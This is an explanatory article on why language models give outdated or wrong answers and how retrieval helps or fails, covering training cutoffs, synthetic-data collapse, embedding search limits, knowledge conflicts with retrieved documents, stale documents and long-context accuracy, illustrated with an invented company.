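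GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023. In the fact-checking test *RealFactBench* (2025), it correctly judged 70.07% of claims from before 2024 but only 48.74% of those from 2025. The two groups contain different claims, so harder questions may explain some of the 21-point drop. With web search, a model in the same study found reliable evidence and refuted a false claim that it had previously accepted.

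### What a corpus leaves out

A later cutoff doesn't add information that people don't publish. Orrin keeps its contracts, salary records and maintenance logs on its own computers. A buyer's reasons for dropping a supplier may be in a private email or unrecorded. Much practical skill was never written down, such as how an experienced mechanic recognises a failing pump by its sound. Retrieval can supply private documents if their owner connects them to the model, but it can't supply unrecorded knowledge.

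Publishers also withhold public text. Website owners can use robots.txt, a file of instructions to crawlers, to keep their pages out of Google's training data and out of Common Crawl (Stanford CRFM, *Google Transparency Report*). *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found that in about a year, owners had fully restricted crawling for about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used public corpus, and for at least 28% of the text from C4's most important, actively maintained sources. Those sources are often news sites, so even a crawl done yesterday can miss much of the best reporting on recent events.

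Models may also miss common knowledge that people seldom write about. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) used French trivia questions and found that most models did best on history and on questions not tied to any period. They did worse on the decades since 2000, although much of that period fell well before their cutoffs. Recent questions were often about popular culture and the news, which were among the models' weakest subjects. The researchers suggest that corpora cover such events less consistently. The gap was smaller for several of the larger models, which is consistent with Li's results on rare facts.

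### AI-written text in later corpora

Newer corpora contain more text written by language models. Some of it comes unlabelled from web crawls, and developers, including Anthropic, add some on purpose. If each generation of models learns partly from the output of the last, errors could build up.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme version in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. The text got worse with each generation. By the ninth, the model continued a passage about medieval church building with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original articles in every round, the decline was much milder.

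When each model is trained only on the previous model's output, rare material tends to disappear first. Suppose that two pages in every thousand mention a certain fact, and that a model which has learned this proportion perfectly writes 1,000 new pages. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.998 to the power of 1,000, or about 13.5%. If that happens, neither the next model nor any later one can learn the fact.

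Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the result depends on throwing the human text away. In the real world, new text joins the old. They trained small language models on simple stories, and the models got worse when each generation's output replaced the previous data but not when it was added to them. They also proved the difference for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. Let *V* be the average error that the first model makes because its data are noisy. After *n* rounds,

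$$\text{replacing: } nV \qquad\qquad \text{adding: } V\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65\,V$$

When each round replaces the data, its random errors add to those of all earlier rounds, and the total grows without limit. When the data accumulate, the batch added in round *n* makes up 1/*n* of the whole, so its errors shift the model by 1/*n* as much. Because *V* is a squared error, that batch contributes *V*/*n*², and the total stays below 1.65*V*.

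This settles the question of runaway collapse more firmly than whether AI-written text does harm, since a 65% increase in error is still harmful. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) showed that, in similar simple models, even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a larger dataset from improving the result.

In experiments closer to real training, the effect of synthetic text depends on how it was made. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on different data mixtures. At the larger data budgets, when a third of the data was web pages rephrased by a model, training reached the same loss five to ten times as fast as on web text alone. Textbook-style passages that a model had written from scratch did worse, and mixtures containing them showed some of the patterns that collapse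 theory predicts. Rephrasing keeps the facts of a human source, while a model writing from scratch can draw only on what is in its weights. The experiments covered a single generation, so they don't show the effects of repeated training on model-written text.

Developers choose and check the synthetic text they add themselves, but they have less control over what a crawler picks up. Crawled synthetic text can also put outdated information on a new page. If a website uses a model with a 2025 cutoff to fill a business directory in the summer of 2026, the new page will name Joan Pike as the head of Orrin Pumps. The next crawl will collect it as a recent page, making the next model more likely to repeat the outdated answer.

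## Finding the right passage

Retrieval helps a model only if the search finds the passage with the answer. Anthropic's 2024 guide *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* advises developers to skip the search for collections under 200,000 tokens (about 500 pages) and put everything into the prompt. Retrieval from larger collections takes several steps, and a passage can get lost at any of them.

### From document to context window

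A program first splits the documents into chunks, usually of no more than a few hundred tokens. Suppose the board minutes of Orrin Pumps, the invented company from earlier, contain the sentences "The board appointed Martin Doyle as chief executive. He took up the post on 16 March 2026." If a chunk ends after the first sentence, the date falls in the next chunk, which refers to Doyle only as "he". A search for "When did Martin Doyle take over?" will probably find the first chunk, which has his name but not the date.

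Neighbouring chunks can overlap so that fewer passages are cut in two. In *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026), the overlap doubled the index and meant that a search could return the same text twice. More sophisticated ways of choosing the boundaries improve accuracy only slightly. *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Śmigielski, Rajkowski and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods. Plain fixed-size chunks took less than a second to make and averaged 87.7% accuracy in the top five results. A method that splits where the topic changes averaged 89.4%, but took 11 minutes on one set of novels. On a Polish question set, having a language model choose the boundaries took almost ten hours and raised accuracy from 96.4% to 97.1%.

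Even a well-cut chunk may depend on text elsewhere in the document. Anthropic's example is a sentence from a financial filing, "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter", which doesn't identify the company or the quarter. To fix this, Anthropic has a language model write 50 to 100 tokens of context to put in front of each chunk. This cut the share of relevant documents missing from the top 20 results from 5.7% to 3.7%, at a one-time cost of about a dollar per million tokens of documents.

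Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into one vector (an embedding) that has to represent everything in it, so text unrelated to the question dilutes the relevant content. *SkillRep* (2026) tested this by adding unneeded sections to the AI agent instruction files that a search should find. Retrieval got worse when each file had one vector, but not when each section had its own. Embeddings also blur exact strings, so a search for "Error code TS-999" may return chunks about error codes in general. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) found that off-the-shelf retrievers have blind spots for particular people and things, and that simple classifiers could predict these blind spots.

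The vectors then go into the index. The vectors for the 21 million Wikipedia passages that Lewis and colleagues used take up about 65 gigabytes, at 768 numbers per vector and four bytes per number. Storing each number less precisely saves space. *Operational Advice for Dense and Sparse Retrievers* (2024) found that this had only a minor effect on quality. Extreme compression does harm quality. In *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (2026), reducing each number to two bits cut the share of questions with a relevant passage in the top five from 70% to 60%. To save time, large indexes compare the question with only some of the vectors, following links from one vector to similar ones, so they can miss the best match.

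When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and scores each candidate chunk by the dot product of the two vectors:

$$s(q,d) = q_1 d_1 + q_2 d_2 + \cdots + q_m d_m$$

If each vector had only two numbers, the question "Who runs Orrin Pumps?" might be (0.6, 0.8). The 2023 magazine profile of Joan Pike could be (0.8, 0.6), and the 2026 press release about Doyle could be (0.96, 0.28). The profile then scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the release scores 0.576 + 0.224 = 0.80, so the older document ranks first.

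Many systems also run a keyword search. The usual formula, BM25, ranks chunks higher when they share words with the question, especially rare words such as "TS-999". Adding BM25 to the embeddings, with the extra context in both, lowered Anthropic's failure rate from 3.7% to 2.9%.

A reranker then scores the best candidates, 150 in that test, by processing each one together with the question. This is more accurate than comparing two vectors made separately, but too slow for a whole collection. Reranking lowered the failure rate to 1.9%, but it cannot recover a passage that the earlier search left out.

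Finally, the program puts the highest-ranked chunks into the context window. Anthropic got better results with 20 chunks than with five or ten, but warned that extra text can distract a model. Overlapping chunks and copies of the same announcement can take up space needed for a different document.

### How many combinations can vectors return?

A search often has to return several documents together. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the dimension of the embeddings, the number of values in each vector, limits which combinations of documents can rank highest.

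Suppose a collection has *n* documents, and for every possible set of *k* documents there should be some query that returns exactly that set. All vectors have length one. To allow for noise, the lowest-scoring document in the set must beat the highest-scoring document outside it by at least 2γ. The dimension *d* must then satisfy

$$d \ge \frac{\ln \binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

where the binomial coefficient counts the possible sets. The proof is short. Any two sets differ, so some document must outscore another for one query and lose to it for the other, each time by 2γ. This is possible only if the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in *d* dimensions grows with the *d*-th power of the radius, so there is room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^*d* balls, and every set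 needs one.

The table gives the minimum dimension for γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical of real models.

| Documents in the collection | Sets of 2 | Sets of 10 | Sets of 100 | Sets of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

Web search engines mostly use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models use about 4,096. The bound therefore rules out some searches that should return hundreds or thousands of documents, but not searches that should return two.

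#### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues also built a dataset, LIMIT, to show the problem in plain language. It has 50,000 short profiles of people and what they like, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes Quokkas?" Exactly two profiles answer each question. All the answers come from the same 46 people, who form 1,035 possible pairs, so the questions cover nearly every pair.

The single-vector models struggled to get even 20% of the right profiles into their top 100 results. Even when the collection contained only the 46 relevant profiles, the best model got less than 60% of the right profiles into its top two results.

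Other methods did much better. BM25 came close to a perfect score on the full set, because the word "quokkas" appears in both the question and the profiles. When the researchers replaced the items in the small collection with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while one embedding model's score fell by 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a reranker, read all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions at once and answered every question correctly. A model that keeps several vectors per text beat the single-vector models by a wide margin but was far from perfect.

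#### What makes LIMIT hard

Research in 2026 has largely ruled out dimension as the reason for these scores. In *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) pointed out that 2*k* + 1 dimensions are enough to return the right *k* documents for every query in a fixed set, so five are enough for LIMIT. In *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval*, Wang, Yin and colleagues proved that the necessary dimension grows with *k*, not with the size of the collection.

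Those results assume exact scores, with no noise. The five-dimensional arrangement guarantees a margin of only about 7 × 10⁻²¹ for 50,000 documents, according to a formula in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026). That is far too small for the numbers computers normally store in an index. But Bangachev and colleagues also proved that the largest possible margin needs a dimension proportional to only *k* log(*n*/*k*), where *n* is the number of documents in the collection and *k* is the number in the set to be retrieved. Making the collection a thousand times larger therefore adds a fixed number of dimensions for each document in the set. This helps explain why embeddings with about 1,000 dimensions work on billions of documents.

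In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) traced the difficulty to how models embed questions. For 20 datasets, they kept the document vectors fixed and used the correct answers to calculate a good vector for each question. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors found at least 95% of the right documents. The vectors that trained models produced from the questions themselves rarely found more than 50%, and often less than 25%. Further training didn't close the gap. On BRIGHT, a set of questions that take reasoning to match with documents, one model found 98% of the right documents for its training questions and 25% for new ones.

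One possible reason is that good question vectors are hard to learn. Wikum and colleagues constructed a task that a small network could solve perfectly, but a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to do better than chance on it. The task is artificial, so it shows that such a barrier can exist, but not that real search runs into it.

The number of dimensions may still matter in systems with short vectors. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) examined 500 failed product searches by hand and attributed 40.2% of them to too few dimensions. It tested vectors of up to 384 dimensions, and the hardest tenth of the queries needed 256.

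#### Several vectors per text

A multi-vector model keeps one vector for each token. To score a document, it takes each vector in the question, finds the most similar vector in the document and averages these best matches:

$$S(Q,P) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \max_{p \in P} \; q \cdot p$$

The vector for "quokkas" can therefore match the same word in a profile, no matter how many other things the person likes. After training on some of LIMIT's questions, a multi-vector model found 99.8% of the right profiles for the others, while a much larger single-vector model found 6.8%. S and colleagues got better results from single vectors, about 40% in the top ten compared with 98% for multiple vectors. But the training lowered their single-vector model's score on MS MARCO, a standard search test, by more than 40%, compared with about 1% for the multi-vector model.

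In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) studied a class of tasks with *m* conditions, each of which a document can meet in several ways. They proved that the dimension of a single vector must grow exponentially with *m* on these tasks, while the total size of a multi-vector representation need only grow as a power of *m*. ANDOR, their test based on this result, uses shopping requests with seven to nine conditions each, such as "black, cream or brown" and "denim or satin". They trained one model to produce both kinds of embedding, and searches with the multi-vector embeddings returned about twice as many of the right products in the top two results as searches with the single-vector embeddings.

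*Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings of Maximum Inner Product Similarity* (2026) gives a related proof about how large a single vector must be to reproduce multi-vector scores. An automated system built on Google's Gemini found the proof, and the researchers then checked and edited it. *NeoMME* (2026) cautions that such proofs and synthetic tests do not show that using several vectors is better for every task.

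Storing a vector for each token also takes more space. At 128 numbers per token, a 100-token passage takes 12,800 numbers, compared with 1,024 for a typical single vector. Developers can reduce the extra search time by using single vectors to pick candidate passages, then scoring only those candidates with their token vectors. In *LEMUR* (2026), vectors of 1,024 numbers picked better candidates on seven of eight datasets than an earlier method's vectors, which were ten times as long.

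### When one document is not enough

Some questions can only be answered from a chain of documents. To find out which city Orrin's chief executive studied in, a system needs the press release that names Doyle, a profile that names his university and a page that gives the university's location. If it finds each document with probability *r*, and the three searches succeed or fail independently, it finds all three with probability *r*³. When *r* is 90%, it finds all three only 73% of the time.

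| Chance of finding each document | Two documents | Three documents | Five documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

Real searches are seldom independent. If the chance of finding each document is 100% for half the questions and 80% for the rest, the average is still 90%, but the system finds all three documents for about 76% of the questions. Repetition in the collection helps more. If two documents state each fact and the system has an independent 90% chance of finding each document, it finds at least one of the two 99% of the time, and all three facts 97% of the time.

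Average recall, the usual measure, hides this problem. A system that finds two of the three documents scores 67% on a question it cannot answer. The system also has to find the documents in order, because the question doesn't mention Doyle and a search for his profile needs his name. Agents that search repeatedly can find them one at a time and retry a failed step.

### Questions that no passage answers

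Suppose Orrin has 3,000 customer complaints on file and a manager asks how many concern leaking seals. No complaint states the total, and a system that puts 20 chunks into the context gives the model at most a few dozen complaints to count, even if the correct total is 400. Questions about missing information are just as difficult. If the manager asks which contracts lack a termination clause, the search will favour contracts that discuss termination, because their wording is closest to the question. To answer either question, a program has to check every document or query a database in which someone has already recorded the relevant details.

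Answering a question such as "What do customers complain about most?" requires a summary of the whole collection. One approach is to write summaries in advance and index them too. Hovagimian (2026, *Evolve*) describes RAPTOR, a system from 2024 that groups similar chunks, summarises each group, then groups and summarises the summaries until they form a tree. A search can return either an original passage or a summary. With GPT-4, RAPTOR raised the best known accuracy on QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts, by 20 percentage points.

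Graph-based retrieval also records how things are connected. In GraphRAG, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024, a language model lists the people, organisations and things in every chunk and the relations between them. An algorithm groups closely connected items, and the model summarises each group. To answer a broad question, the system drafts partial answers from these summaries and combines them.

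The researchers tested this on podcast transcripts and news articles, with another language model judging the answers. Methods that covered the whole collection gave more comprehensive answers than ordinary vector search in 72% to 83% of comparisons, though vector search gave more direct ones. Most of the gain came from covering the whole collection, since summarising the source text without a graph did nearly as well. The best graph summaries beat that simpler method in only 57% of comparisons on the podcasts and 64% on the news.

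The graph's main advantage there was that answering a question from its top-level summaries used over 97% fewer tokens than summarising the text afresh. But building the graph took 281 minutes for about a million tokens of podcasts, so it is worth doing if people ask many broad questions about a collection that seldom changes.

A graph can also shorten a chain of searches. HippoRAG, another system from 2024, starts from the names in the question and spreads scores along the graph's links, so a search for Orrin Pumps can reach Doyle's university in one step. The HippoRAG paper reports results up to 20% better than earlier methods on questions that need several documents. The system matched or beat repeated searching at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost. But the search can't follow the link between Orrin and Doyle if the model that built the graph missed it.

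### Keeping the index current

Editing a document does not by itself change the index. When Orrin puts Doyle on its leadership page, a program has to detect the change, split and embed the new page, and delete the chunks of the old one. If it only adds the new chunks, a search can return both versions. Summaries and graphs that mention Pike also need rebuilding. A developer who switches to a different embedding model has to embed the whole collection again, because vectors from different models are not comparable.

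Deletion is the wrong remedy for documents that are out of date but still worth keeping. The 2023 profile of Pike correctly answers a question about who ran Orrin in 2023, yet it also ranks first for the question of who runs the company now. The dot product has no separate term for a document's date. A developer can add one, for example by halving the score for every two years of age:

$$\text{adjusted score} = s(q,d) \times 2^{-\text{age in years}/2}$$

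In June 2026, the three-year-old profile's score drops from 0.96 to 0.34, while the three-month-old press release drops only from 0.80 to 0.73 and moves into first place. The same rule would sharply lower the score of a ten-year-old page that correctly gives the year Orrin was founded. A fixed penalty for age works better for questions about news than for questions about history, so a system needs some way to tell them apart.

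Hovagimian gives each stored text its own expiry date. A large "teacher" model writes short encyclopedic sections for a small model to use and sets how long each one lasts, from minutes for live prices to years for stable facts. If a search returns an expired section, the teacher updates it before the small model answers. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points higher with these sections than with ordinary chunks. However, the tests used fixed sets of questions, so they provide little evidence about whether expiry dates keep answers current. An update can also be only as recent as the teacher's information.

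Adding documents to a collection can make search worse even if every document is correct. Suppose each irrelevant document has a one in 100,000 chance of outscoring the right one. In a collection of 50,000 documents, usually none or one will. In a collection of 10 million, about 100 will, and the right document will fall out of the top 20. S and colleagues tested this by adding a million general web passages to SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts. The share of relevant documents that single-vector search put in the top ten fell by roughly 20%.

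New documents can also improve answers, as in Lewis and colleagues' test with world leaders. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind ran a longer test, StreamingQA, with dated questions and 14 years of news articles. They added articles quarter by quarter and measured how well the system answered. Adding new articles to the index let the system adapt quickly without changing its weights, but a system with an outdated language model still did worse than one with a retrained model.

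## What models do with retrieved text

A model may give the wrong answer even when a search has put the right document in its context window. For example, in June 2026, a model trained on text up to December 2025 strongly favours "Joan Pike" as chief executive of Orrin Pumps, but a press release in its context names Martin Doyle. In this knowledge conflict, the model should follow the press release. If the document were instead a careless business directory that named the wrong person, the model should keep the answer it learned in training. Both cases involve the same kind of disagreement but need different responses, so the model can't rely on a fixed rule such as "always trust the document".

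How far a model should defer depends on how reliable its two sources are. Suppose its weights give the right answer with probability *m*, and the documents give it with probability *r*, independently. If the two disagree and one of them is right, the odds in favour of the document are

$$\frac{r\,(1-m)}{m\,(1-r)}$$

If a model's weights are right 90% of the time and retrieved documents are right 95% of the time, the odds are about two to one for the document when the two disagree. If the documents are right only 70% of the time, the odds are almost four to one against the document. For facts that change, the weights' accuracy, *m*, falls every month after the training cutoff, so a model should defer to recent documents more readily about chief executives than about capital cities.

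### Experiments with altered documents

Researchers test which source a model follows by altering a document and comparing the model's answers with and without it. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) paired 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and place names with documents that contained the answers, then changed those answers by various amounts. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, which was 30 milligrams in the original document. GPT-4o answered 20 without a document, 30 with the original and 45 when the figure was changed to 45, but it went back to 20 when the figure was changed to 300.

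When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When only the document was right, both models kept their own wrong answer about 4% of the time. Models were more likely to adopt an altered value from the document if it was close to their own answer, or if they had given their own answer a low probability.

Earlier experiments produced contradictory results. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped one name for another in a passage, and models ignored the change about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues later used fluent passages written to support a wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to the crude swaps, which left the rest of the passage consistent with the original name.

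Jeripity Venkata also tested newer models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, with a single false sentence as the document. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence. The last row comes from a smaller test of 100 questions.

| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
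| False sentence, then the question | 99 | 98 | 98 | 85 | 96 |
| Model answers first, then sees the false sentence | 85 | 84 | 96 | 73 | 53 |
| Prompt warns of errors and asks for the model's own knowledge | 8 | 6 | 12 | 51 | 71 |

Without the false sentence, the models answered 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases they exchanged one wrong answer for another. But in a version of the test that reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, it followed the false sentence almost equally often whether that answer had been right (98.2%) or wrong (98.3%).

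The instruction made the largest difference, but it would not help Orrin's customers, because a model that relies on its own knowledge will answer "Joan Pike" however many press releases are in its context. The instruction may also fail when the text is longer and more persuasive. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave GPT-5.2 multiple-choice questions, each with a passage, and told it to answer from its own knowledge. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible.

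The same experiments show that models sometimes fail to follow a document when they should. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to rely only on the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that matched its knowledge. *MemoReason* (2026) compared nine models' answers about factual documents and fictitious versions of them. On questions whose answers differed between the two versions, all nine did worse with the fictitious text, six of them significantly. The models may have copied remembered answers, but familiar names may also make a text easier to follow.

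Facts that change often may be especially hard to correct with a document. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes experiments in which the best predictor of a model's resistance to correction was how many times editors had changed the fact on Wikidata. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but used mostly stable facts, such as who directed a film. Augenstein also warns that artificial documents exaggerate both how strongly models follow evidence and how strongly they resist it, as both effects were weaker with real web text.

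One proposed remedy is to teach the model fewer facts. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and Kerschke (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced names in the training corpus with anonymous labels, so that the model learned the language but little about particular people and organisations. When the retrieved evidence was imperfect, these models did up to 20% to 25% better than standard ones, in relative terms. However, when a search finds nothing, they have little knowledge of their own to draw on.

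### Whether the user hears of the conflict

A model can use a doubtful document and still warn the user about it. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 86 questions in health, psychology and economics. All five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, could answer each question correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, a language model wrote a document that argued for a wrong answer.

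In one question, a young man with a stab wound had symptoms that called for draining the sac around the heart. The false document recommended draining the space around the lungs instead and included medical references. Luo and colleagues asked the models to work the text into personal study notes or an emergency department's protocol.

In a multiple-choice version of the test, the models usually chose the false answer. Across these questions and two older test sets, only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models often mentioned it in their reasoning, which many chat programs hide, but not in their answers.

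On the writing tasks, the models flagged nearly every document whose claims were scientifically impossible, but only about a quarter of those with the most plausible false claims. Users therefore got the fewest warnings about the errors they were least likely to catch. Higher stakes made little difference to how often the models flagged a false claim. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse.

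### Documents that used to be right

An honest but outdated document can mislead a model just as well. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. One was the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. The researchers took the questions a model answered correctly without documents, added one outdated document and counted how many answers became wrong.

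With a neutral prompt, an outdated document made a Llama model abandon 30% of its right answers and a Qwen model abandon 37%. When the prompt told them to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 lost 74 of its 83 right answers on medical questions. With up-to-date documents, the four open-weight models in the comparison gave the document's answer 97% to 100% of the time, so their main problem was not distinguishing enough between old and new documents.

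For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document unchanged and varied only the date of the question, setting it before or after the guidance lapsed. The models' answers changed little. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 cases when a sentence gave the end date and in all 50 when a small table did.

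A line such as "Joan Pike, chief executive from 2015 to March 2026" should therefore help a model more than a profile that is only dated 2023, but someone has to write that line. A program that ranked search results partly by date needed no such editing, but it reduced the error rate by only 4.6 to 10 points, and only when the dates were accurate.

Models can still give outdated answers when the new document is retrieved alongside the old one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) gave two Qwen models the latest statement of a fact, then replaced an unrelated statement in the context with an obsolete version of that fact. Both models became less accurate, and every answer that went from right to wrong changed to the obsolete value. The test was small and synthetic, but it kept the context the same length, so the obsolete statement itself must have caused the errors.

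### Sufficient context

A document can be accurate, recent and about the right company and still not contain the answer. A 2026 article about Orrin's new factory is relevant to the question of who runs the firm, but it doesn't help if it never names the chief executive. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite and plausible answer to the question. Judging this doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can run the check while it is in use. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgements matched human ones on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

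Joren and colleagues used this check to sort questions from three public test sets, then graded each response as correct, wrong or an abstention. In MuSiQue, where each question requires several linked facts, the context was insufficient for 55.4% of questions.

When the retrieved text contained enough information to answer the question, the large models of the time usually answered correctly, but when they failed they tended to give a wrong answer instead of abstaining. When the text didn't contain enough information, they were still right 35% to 62% of the time. Often the model had already learned the answer in training, or the text supplied a missing step in a chain of reasoning. Some questions needed only a yes or no, which a model can guess. In many other cases, the models made up an answer.

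Adding documents made every model abstain less often:

| Model | Abstained without documents (%) | Abstained with documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 31.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100.0 | 18.6 |

Part of this drop is the intended effect of retrieval, since the documents often contained the answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) shows the harm more clearly, with figures for Gemma, a smaller Google model. Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions when it had no documents and to 66.1% when the documents were insufficient. Questions with insufficient documents may be harder than average, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The researchers suspect that having any context makes a model more confident.

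Models sometimes answer correctly even when the context is insufficient, and a system that refused whenever it was would lose these answers. Joren and colleagues trained a simple classifier that combined the sufficiency check with the model's stated confidence, and had the system abstain when the combined score was low. Among the questions it still answered, the share of correct answers rose by between 2% and 10%. A system can also use the check to decide whether to search again, as in the Google product described in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026).

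The check does not detect stale answers. The 2023 profile of Joan Pike gives a definite and plausible answer to who runs Orrin Pumps, so it would probably count as sufficient.

### Position and length

A passage's position in the context can also affect whether a model uses it. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo 20 passages per question, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. The model answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the passage came first, 63.2% when it came last and 53.8% when it was tenth. It scored 56.1% with no passages at all, slightly better than when the answer was in the tenth.

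Mohsin and colleagues give several reasons why models use long contexts poorly. Training includes few very long texts, so models get little practice with distant positions, and the signals that mark a token's position become harder to tell apart. Long contexts also create more competition for attention. For each token it writes, a model spreads attention weights that add up to one over everything in the context. If one relevant token has a score of *s* and *N* other tokens have a score of zero, the relevant token receives a weight of

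$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+N}$$

The relevant token keeps half of the total weight when its score *s* equals ln *N*, where *N* is the number of other tokens. Increasing *N* from a thousand to a million only doubles the required score, from 6.9 to 13.8, so irrelevant text does limited damage. A near-match does far more, because a single other token with the same score gets as much weight as the relevant one. An old article about Orrin's chief executive is a worse distraction than many pages about the weather.

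Models do worse on longer texts, though newer models have reduced the drop quickly. They can now easily find one out-of-place sentence in a long text, so researchers have made the tests harder. *NoLiMa* (2025) removed the shared wording that lets a model match the question to the right sentence, and GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. In another test, MRCR, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro averaged 77% on the eight-request version with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, but scored 26.3% at a million. Three months later, Anthropic reported 76% at a million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 18.5% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5.

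Retrieving more documents can reduce accuracy. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to each ClashEval question, GPT-4o and Claude Opus became less accurate overall, though they also followed the false document less often. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* also found that accuracy fell as the amount of retrieved text grew, even when the context included the latest statement.

Long contexts make retrieval unnecessary only for small collections. The Wikipedia passages that Lewis and colleagues indexed would fill more than 2,000 context windows of a million tokens each. Even when a collection fits, processing all of it takes more computation than processing a few selected passages, and the context then includes every outdated version of a document in the collection as well as the current one.

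With long contexts, the search doesn't have to be as precise. A system can give the model whole documents, so an answer no longer gets lost because a chunk ended one sentence too early. Orrin's 3,000 customer complaints, at 200 tokens each, would be 600,000 tokens, and a model could look through all of them for common themes.

### Faithful summaries and supported citations

A summary is faithful if everything in it follows from the source, whether or not the source is true. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, publishes a leaderboard that ranks models by faithfulness. Each model summarises a set of documents using only the text provided, and a second model trained for the purpose checks whether the source supports the summary. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fail the check, so it isn't comparable with the rate of the same name in AA-Omniscience.

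In November 2025 Vectara replaced the short articles in its test, on which the best models had error rates below 2%, with about 7,700 longer ones from fields such as law, medicine and finance. When the new version launched, the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an error rate of 3.3%, while the much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. Several other reasoning models were above 10%. One possible reason for the higher rates is that a model that knows more about the subject adds or infers more, and the test counts even a true addition as an error if the source doesn't support it.

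Small error rates add up when a program relies on many summaries. If 5% of summaries contain an unsupported claim and the errors are independent, a report based on 20 summaries has a 64% chance of including at least one. Automatic grading also introduces errors. Sun and colleagues found that when a source contradicts a language model's own knowledge, that knowledge biases the model's grading, so it may mark down a faithful summary of a mistaken document.

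Citations let readers check an answer if the cited pages support it. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues had people check the answers of four AI search engines, including Bing Chat. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. The first figure is lower partly because some sentences had no citation.

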